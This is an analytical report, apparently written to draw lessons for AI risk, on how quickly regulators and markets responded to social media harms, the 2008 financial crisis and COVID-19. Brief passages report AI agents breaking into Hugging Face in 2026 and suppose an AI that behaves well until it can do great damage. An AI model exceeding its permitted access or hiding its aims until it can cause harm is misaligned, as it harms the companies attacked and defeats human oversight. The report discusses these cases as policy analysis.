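Facebook had 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 and 3.07 billion ten years later, a doubling time of about 7.6 years. Instagram grew from one million users in December 2010 to three billion in September 2025, doubling every 15 months on average, although the last threefold increase took more than seven years. User numbers are only a rough measure of harm, since most users come to no serious harm and the products changed over time, but they show how much larger the task of regulating these companies became. A regulator who had acted on the 2011 warning could have set rules for Instagram while it was a small company and few users would have objected.

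Reports of a newer harm, child sexual exploitation involving AI, have grown much faster. They rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, according to Childlight institute research cited in IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*. The number doubled about every four months, although Childlight's Debi Fry cautioned that better detection and reporting might explain some of the increase. In November 2026 Ofcom announced stricter rules on detecting and removing abuse material, which it expects to take effect in early 2027.

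### Did the rules work?

The early results from Australia are modest. The online safety regulator's evaluation, summarized in Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*, found that the share of under-16s with accounts fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in three months. Overall use, including browsing without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. About half of those who still had accounts said they had never faced an age check. A separate study in the *BMJ*, which followed 408 adolescents, found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect. Three months is a short time to change a habit, and the regulator plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years.

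The government has already doubled the law's maximum penalty to A$109.2 million. It has also secured support for a broader duty of care with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, according to Boursorama's *Les géants de la tech pourraient se voir infliger des amendes*.

In Britain, fines have changed websites' behaviour without bringing in much money. *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, reports that by October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth over £7 million on 11 providers, but only two had paid, a total of £135,000 (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom's chief executive told MPs that, of the nine providers that had not paid, two had introduced age checks and four had blocked British visitors, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. The other three were still available without having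 dealt with the risks. Most of Ofcom's early targets were small services based overseas, so these results are weak evidence of whether the Act can change Instagram or TikTok. In autumn 2026 Ofcom did open an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of a new Instagram feature before launching it.

The best evidence of success comes from Germany. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that posts became less hateful after the NetzDG law. Crimes against refugees also fell more in places with more far-right social media use, by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation increase in that use.

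### Was the delay prudent?

An optimist can argue that governments were right to wait, because the harm was uncertain and a society can change its rules later. The research on teenagers supports the claim that the harm was uncertain. Early rules also had drawbacks. Critics of NetzDG feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines, and Russian legislators soon cited it as a model for their own law. Many Australian children have kept using social media despite the ban there, so a ban ten years earlier might not have achieved much either.

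But waiting is valuable only if it produces information, and Rinehart's argument about real options depends on this. Much of the most useful evidence came from a leak, and the scientific dispute was still unresolved when Australia acted. In 2011, governments could have required companies to share data with researchers without restricting anyone's speech or access. That requirement would have been easy to reverse and would have made the wait more informative.

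Harms are also harder to reverse for a teenager than for a society. If adolescence runs from 13 to 18, a 15-year lag in regulation spans three successive groups of teenagers. Most of them were probably fine, but a later law does not remedy the harm to the rest. Some of the worst harms, such as suicide after online blackmail, are permanent.

The delay is much harder to defend in Myanmar. If the window for responding closed when the army began its campaign in August 2017, it had lasted three years and nine months. Facebook didn't ban the army's commander until a year later, and even a response as fast as Germany's, which took 5.7 years, would have come too late. An earlier ban might not have stopped an army that had persecuted the Rohingya for decades. But people with direct knowledge had warned Facebook, which had the power to act, and smaller outbreaks of violence came before the largest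 one. James's immune-system argument relies on early harms like these provoking a response in time.

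## How fast did regulators and central banks act before and after the 2008 financial crisis?

The 2008 financial crisis was a more favourable test for institutions than social media was. The United States already had a central bank, the Federal Reserve, and several financial regulators, some of which could inspect a company's books or lend it billions of dollars without asking Congress. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued one of the world's largest insurers the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But officials had been receiving warnings about the underlying danger for 14 years, and by December 2026 American regulators still had not finished one of the main reforms.

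### Mortgage securities and credit default swaps

Securitization turns loans into tradable investments. A lender pools thousands of mortgages and sells securities that entitle their owners to the borrowers' repayments. Owners of the riskiest securities take the first losses, so owners of the safest lose money only if a great many borrowers default. Because the lender has passed on the risk, it has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. Financial firms issued $4 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2003 and 2007, according to *Deregulation* (2011), by Brooksley Born, a former regulator who sat on the official inquiry into the crisis.

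A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. But the buyer does not have to own the loan or bond, and sellers, unlike insurers, did not have to set aside reserves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010) dates the first swaps on corporate debt to 1994. In one early type of deal, the bank that made the loans bore losses of up to 1.5 per cent of the loans' value, investors bore losses between 1.5 and 7 per cent, and the seller of a swap covered anything beyond that. Losses above 7 per cent seemed so unlikely that sellers charged very little to cover them.

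These swaps qualify as a technological shock because little limited their spread. Banks needed no factories to produce them. In 1999 a trade association published standard definitions that made the contracts easier to copy. Banks could also bet on mortgage securities that neither they nor their customers owned, so the supply of houses and borrowers did not limit the number of bets. Goldman Sachs alone created and sold more than $70 billion of securities made from such bets.

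The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, first counted credit default swaps at the end of 2004, when they totaled $6.3 trillion (Langton 2005, *OTC derivatives market expands*). Three years later the total was $58 trillion (BIS 2008, *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2007*), which means the market had doubled about every 11 months.

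These figures exaggerate the money at stake, because they measure the face value of the debt covered and can count the same debt many times. Replacing all the swaps at the end of 2007 would have cost about $2 trillion. But some firms' exposure grew almost as fast as these figures. A unit of the insurer AIG increased its sales of credit protection from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011).

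### The warnings that officials rejected

The first credible warning came in May 1994 from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. It reported that the sudden failure of a large dealer in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on that of something else) could endanger the whole financial system and lead to a bailout. The auditors were especially concerned about dealers owned by securities and insurance firms, because hardly anyone supervised those dealers. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

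On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives traded on exchanges, asked for comments on whether it should change its approach to derivatives traded privately. It did not propose any rules. The agency's chair, Brooksley Born, said in the CFTC's *Release* (1998) that substantial changes in the market required a review. On the same day Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt announced that they had "grave concerns", as POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts.

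One of their concerns was legal. The SEC told Congress that the CFTC could regulate swaps only by treating them as futures or commodity options. Futures generally had to trade on an exchange, so banks feared that courts would declare existing swaps void. This was a reasonable objection to Born's method, and Congress could have addressed it by giving some agency clear authority. But Greenspan objected to regulation itself, telling Congress that it was unnecessary for contracts that professionals negotiated in private.

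That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, nearly defaulted on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion, acquired with less than $5 billion of its own capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 of the fund's trading partners to rescue it. In October, Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from regulating private derivatives, so it had taken less than six months to stop the regulator. The rescue cost taxpayers nothing, which let opponents of regulation argue that the market had coped.

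In 1999, after Born had left the CFTC, the president's advisers on financial markets unanimously recommended keeping most private derivatives outside its control. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 put this into law and also prevented states from applying their gambling laws to these derivatives. The whole market for private derivatives grew more than sevenfold by June 2008. Born blames the faith in self-regulation that Greenspan spread, along with lobbying. Financial firms spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis.

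Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, gave another warning in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He argued that finance rewarded managers for taking risks, such as selling credit default swaps, that produced steady profits and, very rarely, an enormous loss. If banks were unsure about one another's losses, he wrote, they might stop lending to each other and cause a full-blown crisis.

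Rajan presented the paper to central bankers at a conference in Wyoming that celebrated Greenspan's career. Lawrence Summers, who as deputy Treasury secretary had opposed Born, called the paper's basic premise largely misguided. Banks were making record profits, and Rajan could not say when a crisis would come. He also thought a catastrophic meltdown was still improbable. Even persuading the audience might not have been enough, because the 2000 Act had left no American regulator with the power to write rules for most swaps.

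From 1994, the Federal Reserve did have the power to set standards for mortgage lenders across the country. Consumer groups, its own staff and one of its governors, Edward Gramlich, warned it that lending was deteriorating. Although it could act in a day, it adopted strong rules only in July 2008, because its leaders had not accepted that there was a problem. "The mind-set was there should be no regulation," its general counsel told the inquiry. Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, called this inaction the Federal Reserve's most severe failure of the episode.

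Born has a stake in the question, and the inquiry's members disagreed about causes. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey (2011) objected to explanations that blamed any single cause, including unregulated derivatives. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, holds that derivatives played a minor role except at AIG. AIG is a large exception, but the critics are probably right that regulating swaps alone would not have prevented the housing bubble. If so, officials' failure to act on mortgages mattered more, and they had clear warnings about those too.

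### The rescues of 2008

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. AIG had sold $79 billion of swaps on risky mortgage securities without setting aside reserves or protecting itself in any other way. As the securities lost value and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its customers demanded collateral that it did not have. On Tuesday evening the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to the company.

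The Federal Reserve could move this fast because a law from the 1930s let it lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if five of its governors agreed. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) took a little longer. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for the $700 billion fund on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell more that day than they had in decades. Four days later the House approved the fund, and President Bush signed it into law. The first money reached banks on 28 October.

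The Treasury had asked for the fund in order to buy bad mortgage assets, but it soon decided to buy bank shares instead, which was quicker. The law's broad wording allowed the change. On 8 October, Britain had announced its own plan to invest in banks, and six central banks, including the Federal Reserve, had cut interest rates together.

Counting from Lehman's failure makes these responses look faster than they were. The crisis had begun 13 months earlier, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage assets. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JP Morgan buy a failing investment bank, Bear Stearns, but over the next six months the government did not obtain a legal procedure for safely closing another such bank. Officials later said they had lacked the legal power to save Lehman, but the economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman had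 enough collateral for a loan. If the count starts with the first credible warning, as it did for social media, even the rescue of AIG, which came one day after Lehman failed, took 14 years.

### Writing the new rules

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform, on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure. The 2,300-page act left some 30 agencies to write roughly 400 rules or studies, according to American Banker's *Dodd-Frank*. The law firm Davis Polk tracked their progress. A projection in InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) put the number finished after one year at 49, or about 12 per cent. After three years, agencies had finished 40 per cent and missed 172 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, according to beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013). The share finished reached 63 per cent after five years, according to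 InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary*. A year later it was 70 per cent, and a fifth of the rules had not yet been proposed, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

Minor and major rules count equally in these totals. Parker Poe's *Dodd-Frank Act Progress Report Summer 2011* (2011) noted that Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, had admitted that the agency would not meet Congress's timetable. By 2015 he was running the derivatives industry's trade association, which claimed that much of the framework for derivatives was in place, DerivSource reported. The association had an interest in saying so, but it was broadly right. Since March 2013, large dealers had had to put common swaps through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both.

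For derivatives, the recognition lag was about 14.3 years if it ended in September 2008, when the SEC's chairman asked Congress for power over credit default swaps. The decision lag was 1.8 years and the implementation lag 2.7, for a total of 18.8 years, or 14.8 counting from Born's proposal. Once officials accepted the need for a law, they took only about four and a half years to pass and apply one. If they had accepted the need in May 1998 and worked at the same pace, the rules would have been in force by the end of 2002, when the market was a small fraction of its later size. Congress would probably have moved more slowly without a crisis, but it could have taken almost six years longer and still finished before September 2008.

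Some agencies moved slowly mainly because they had to publish drafts, consider comments and justify the costs, not because they were reluctant. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on elections to company boards because the agency had assessed the rule's economic effects badly, and this made other agencies more careful. The Volcker rule, a part of Dodd-Frank that restricts banks' speculation with their own money, received more than 18,000 comments. Regulators finished it in December 2013, and most of it applied from July 2015. They simplified and loosened it in 2019.

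Supervisors could start a lasting reform quickly where they already had the authority. In February 2009 the Federal Reserve and other agencies announced that they would test whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a deeper recession. They published the results in May and told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion. Dodd-Frank later required such stress tests regularly.

### Basel III and the partial reversal

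Basel III is an international agreement on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators from the main economies agreed on its core in 2010 and on its last part in December 2017. The United States adopted the core in 2013 and gave banks several years to comply. American agencies proposed rules for the last part in July 2023, but banks lobbied hard against them. In March 2026 the agencies issued a new proposal, which Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) notes that the new proposal set no deadline for banks.

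The delay also changed what the rules would do. The 2023 draft would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 20 per cent, whereas the 2026 version would lower them by about 5 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that she expected to finish the rules before the end of the year. A lawsuit accuses Bowman of meeting bank chiefs secretly to influence the rules, and the Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss it on the grounds that the rules are not final (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026).

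| Action | Time after Lehman's failure |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve agrees to lend to AIG | 1 day |
| Congress creates TARP | 18 days |
| Britain announces its plan to invest in banks | 23 days |
| First TARP money reaches banks | 43 days |
| Dodd-Frank becomes law | 1.8 years |
| Large dealers must clear common swaps | 4.5 years |
| Volcker rule applies to most trading | 6.8 years |
| United States finishes Basel III | More than 18 years |

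Governments have loosened other reforms too. In 2018 Congress freed many medium-sized American banks from the strictest supervision. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023, and a Federal Reserve review concluded that the looser approach had impeded effective supervision. Regulators closed the bank on a Friday and guaranteed all its deposits by Sunday evening. More recently, regulators eased a limit on the largest banks' borrowing, a change banks could adopt from January 2026 (Infobae, *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital*, 2026). The Federal Reserve also voted 6–1 in September to average stress test results over two years and to consult on the scenarios each year (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

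Bowman argues that the original rules overlapped and sometimes required more capital than the risks justified. Regulators also expect the looser borrowing limit to have little effect on the system's strength, because large banks hold more capital than the law requires. That may be correct, and most of the post-crisis framework survives. The largest American banks' main capital ratio more than doubled in the decade after 2009. But supporters of strict rules have had to keep defending them, long after public anger about the crisis faded, against an industry that still follows the details closely.

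### Did the rescue make up for the delay?

The world avoided a second Great Depression, which is a reason for optimism about institutions. American unemployment peaked at 10 per cent in 2009, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. *The Financial Crisis: Lessons for the Next One* (2015), by the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi, estimated that without the rescues, the stimulus and the Federal Reserve's other measures, unemployment would have approached 16 per cent and output would have fallen by almost 14 per cent instead of 4. These figures come from a model, and both economists had supported the measures, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, few economists doubt that letting the panic run would have been far worse. The rescue was also cheap. The government made a profit on AIG, and the Congressional Budget Office eventually put TARP's net cost at about $31 billion.

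The crisis cost far more. In *How Bad Was It?* (2013), Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the United States had lost, or would lose, $6 trillion to $14 trillion of output, equal to $50,000 to $120,000 per household. The range is wide because the loss depends on how fast the economy would have grown without the crisis and how long the damage lasts. By the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

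By September 2008, it was largely too late to prevent a severe recession, but there was still time to prevent a depression, and the rescue did so. It worked partly because much of the immediate danger was a panic, in which lenders refused to lend to firms that might fail. A central bank can replace those lenders because it can create as much money as they withdraw. No government has a comparable remedy for a dangerous AI model that thousands of people have already copied.

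Even in finance, emergency rescues depend on the law. The bailouts were so unpopular that Dodd-Frank restricted the emergency powers behind them. The Federal Reserve now needs the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending and can lend only through programmes open to many firms. It used such programmes within days in 2020 and 2023, but it could not legally repeat its loan to AIG.

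## Do markets react sooner than governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to fix many of AI's faults without waiting for regulators, because unreliable products lose money. Markets can respond to a danger without a new law or a hearing, and a company's costs can rise within a day if investors, insurers or customers become alarmed.

An early market reaction reduces the danger only under three conditions. Someone must profit from being right early. The harm must fall on the buyer or the seller, or a court must make one of them pay for harm to others, because otherwise neither has a financial reason to prevent it. Finally, anyone who bets on the danger must be able to collect the winnings.

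| Mechanism | How it could correct a danger | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Investors sell, so the company pays more to raise money | A way to bet against the company, and a payout before the bettor runs out of money |
| Credit ratings | A lower rating makes borrowing more expensive | An agency that gains more from accuracy than from pleasing its clients |
| Insurance | Insurers charge more for risky conduct or refuse to cover it | Enough past losses to set a premium, and losses that don't all come at once |
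| Liability | Courts make the company compensate its victims | A victim who can prove the cause, and a company rich enough to pay |
| Loss of customers | Buyers go elsewhere | Buyers who can see the harm, care about it and have an alternative |

### Mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007

Until mid-2005, investors who thought American mortgage lending was reckless had no easy way to bet against it. That June a trade association published a standard credit default swap for mortgage securities. In January 2006 a group of banks launched the ABX, a family of indices that tracked the prices of these swaps. The indices provided a public price for the risk of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records.

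American house prices peaked in 2006. By the end of February 2007, the newest index of the lowest-rated subprime mortgage securities had lost more than a quarter of its value. Lenders could no longer sell their loans, and New Century, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in April. New subprime lending had almost stopped by the end of 2007, months before the Federal Reserve adopted strong mortgage rules in July 2008. The market therefore reacted before the regulator, but after lenders had made most of the bad loans.

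Being right early was also difficult. Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager who began buying the swaps in 2005, had to stop his clients from withdrawing their money before his bets paid off.

The rating agencies were slower. Moody's and Standard & Poor's did not announce mass downgrades until July 2007, about five months after the index plunged. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business to a rival. Share prices were slower still. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record in October 2007, two months after BNP Paribas froze its funds.

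### Share prices in early 2020

The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan because of COVID-19. It then fell by 34 per cent in 33 days. By the end of February it had lost about an eighth of its value, two weeks before the US president declared a national emergency. Some investors had noticed the danger sooner. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner, 2020) found that shares in American companies with close ties to China were already doing worse than others in the weeks before the general fall.

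Selling shares did not slow the virus. On 18 August about a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19, but the index was at a record again because the Federal Reserve and Congress had supported companies' finances. Investors were pricing future profits, and most of the deaths had little effect on them.

### The boycott of Facebook

In June 2020 American civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for a month because of hateful posts. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Unilever and Coca-Cola. On 26 June, nine days after the campaign began, Facebook's shares fell by 8 per cent and the company announced a ban on more kinds of hateful advertisement.

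The pressure did not last. Facebook had more than eight million advertisers, many of them small businesses with no good alternative. Its shares recovered within two weeks, and its revenue from July to September was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. The boycott came 6.6 years after Callan's meeting with Facebook in November 2013, almost a year longer than Germany's first fine took.

### Insurers and AI

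Insurers began to limit their exposure to AI before the incidents of 2026. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley's wording would apply to any use of AI, but that AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion immediately.

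Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that more and more insurers were filing to use the exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

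Insurers especially fear losses that happen at the same time. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but that a fault in one widely used model could trigger thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay twice that. If all the companies rely on the same model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays it as a single $10 billion loss about once a century.

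When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the company using the AI has to bear them. That company may demand a better product or simply go uninsured, so an exclusion doesn't by itself make AI safer. Cover that comes with conditions does more to reduce the risk. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes how Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests models for weaknesses before agreeing to cover them and refuses some uses, including medical diagnosis. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, also sells AI cover. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the lawyer Darryl Smith calls the exclusions a step towards defining and pricing AI risks. If he is right, insurers that are now withdrawing cover may later offer better cover.

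Cyber insurers were adapting their policies by late August 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The law firm Stewarts thinks a victim's ordinary cyber policy may still pay for such an attack, because typical policies cover unauthorized access by a person or a program. The developer's own cover is less certain, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). National Law Review's *Rogue AI* argues that a developer can't escape liability by blaming the system's autonomy. Developers who are probably liable and may not be insured have a financial reason to contain their agents.

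### Investors and the incidents of 2026

Share prices still rose after the attack on Hugging Face. About a month later, CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* reported that shares were at record highs on strong corporate earnings.

Shares in AI companies fell on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed 3.3 per cent lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 11 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

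Investors seem to have feared lower spending on AI more than they feared AI. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) warned of what a "rethink of AI spending" would do to the economy. Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) attributes the rise to the money these companies would save if they could stop building data centres, and adds that expensive oil and rising bond yields were also worrying investors. Eight days later the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record, according to Financial Express' *US 30-year Treasury yield hits 5.44%, highest since 2004*.

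Nvidia fell more than twice as far on 4 December, by nearly 8 per cent during the day. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* attributes the fall mainly to a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled almost 20 per cent below its target. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) mentions a second cause, a possible delay to one of Nvidia's regulatory filings. In both months investors sold shares at the prospect of slower growth. If that pattern continues, the risk of a falling share price will discourage companies from making the pauses that a dangerous model might require.

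### What interest rates might reveal

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, the returns on loans after inflation, to infer whether investors expect transformative AI. They meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect such AI to make them rich or kill everyone have little or no reason to save. That leaves less money to lend, which raises real interest rates.

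The argument rests on a standard equation, r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including for their chance of dying), σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and g is the growth rate. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 per cent raises the real interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent.

At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses similar reasoning to support the paper's forecast.

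Share prices are harder to interpret. As the working paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) explains, safe AI might raise them and lethal AI would lower them, so they could stay unchanged if investors expected some chance of both.

By August 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached about 3 per cent, near an 18-year high. In the model Chow and colleagues used, a rise of 1.4 points corresponds to roughly a one-in-four chance of transformative AI by 2043. But CNA attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, economic growth and expected increases in central bank rates. Borrowing by AI companies can raise interest rates even if nobody expects transformative AI.

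The evidence from individual AI releases points the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simplest model, investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance.

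Other theories fit the same falls. James Paron and Howard Kung suggest that AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer (The Two Cents, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*). The economist Caleb Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. But in a newer model by Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls almost to zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. This can happen partly because the gains may go to people who own risky assets, while everyone else expects to be poorer and buys safe bonds.

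Even if the original theory is right, interest rates are weak evidence about catastrophe in particular. In the model of Chow and colleagues, increasing the chance that transformative AI is lethal from 0 to 100 per cent raises the real rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. Rates also cannot settle the dispute between the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups. If every catastrophe meant extinction, the concerned group's 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, spread evenly over the rest of the century, would add about 0.3 percentage points to interest rates, while the sceptics' 0.12 per cent would add less than 0.002. The actual rate moved by more than four times the gap between those two figures in under four years. Low rates are better evidence against a very high risk in the next few years, which should raise rates much more.

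### Why extinction is hard to price

A contract that paid $1 million upon human extinction would be worthless however likely extinction was, because nobody could collect the money. Andrews and Farboodi write an asset's price as the expected value of M × Y, where Y is the payout and M is the value investors place on having money in that situation. After extinction M is zero, whatever Y is, so the risk lowers the prices of all assets that pay on the same date by the same proportion. A trader can't profit from the risk by buying one of these assets and selling another.

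An investor can still bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is time to spend the winnings. A sudden catastrophe would leave no such time. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who expects extinction can gain at once by borrowing and spending, whether or not others ever agree. This is true, but the few people who expect extinction can borrow only so much. Some evidence suggests that people save according to how long they expect to live. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Chow and colleagues found essentially no evidence on how existential risk affects interest rates.

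Liability has a similar limit. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $100 trillion of damage. If it has a 1 per cent chance of causing that damage, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but its shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion. Liability doesn't apply to extinction at all, because nobody would be alive to sue.

### Would smaller losses come first?

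Insurers and investors could help reduce the risk of extinction without pricing it, by responding to the smaller losses that would probably precede it. If the weakness that lets an agent break into another company could also cause a much larger disaster, a developer that fixes it to avoid lawsuits reduces both risks. This is the market's version of James's immune system, and it is the best reason to expect markets to help. Some of these losses have already led to lawsuits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI-generated claim that the state had sued Wolf River, according to AI Central.

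The argument depends on small and large harms sharing a cause. Lawsuits over invented facts give Google a reason to make its summaries more accurate, but they do little to prevent an engineered pandemic. An AI that behaved well until it could do great damage would cause no early losses. The incentive is also too small, since a developer that pays only for the small harms it causes will spend too little on preventing the large ones.

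To correct this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable one, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then pay for near misses while they were still solvent and the courts still functioned. But this market correction would have to wait for government, because judges or legislators would first have to adopt the rule.

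## How much did weeks of delay cost in the COVID-19 pandemic?

The COVID-19 pandemic is one of the best-documented cases of a harm that grew exponentially while governments decided what to do. The warnings were public and reached nearly every government within the same few weeks. Researchers recorded what each government did and on which day, so they could compare countries and estimate how much harm delay caused.

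In some ways a virus is easier to act against than a technology. No company owned the coronavirus or lobbied for it, and it had no users who would resist giving it up. Governments already had laws on infectious disease, and many had pandemic plans. In other ways a virus is harder to act against. Governments had no developer they could order to stop, and the measures that slowed the virus burdened everyone, not just a few firms.

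### From the first reports to the lockdowns

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. On 20 January, an adviser to the Chinese government confirmed that the virus was passing from person to person. This is the best date for the first credible warning, because the December notice identified neither the virus nor the danger that it would spread. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January.

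Britain confirmed its first cases the next day, but its official inquiry later described February as "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, and that official activity slowed during the school holiday. Imperial College London's *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce Covid-19 mortality* (2020), a report on when to introduce restrictions, is dated 6 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated. The government advised people to avoid contact with others on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. The order became legally binding in England three days later.

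If recognition ended with the advice of 16 March, the recognition lag was 56 days, the decision lag 7 days and the implementation lag 3 days, for a total of 66 days. As with social media, accepting that there was a problem took most of the time.

Counting days can mislead, however, because the virus reached countries at different times. Italy's national lockdown took effect 50 days after the warning, when the country had 7,375 confirmed cases, according to Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*. India took 65 days and South Africa 67, almost the same as Britain, but they had only 434 and 927 confirmed cases, compared with more than 6,000 in Britain. All these countries missed many infections, and India and South Africa may have missed a larger share, but both probably acted earlier in their epidemics.

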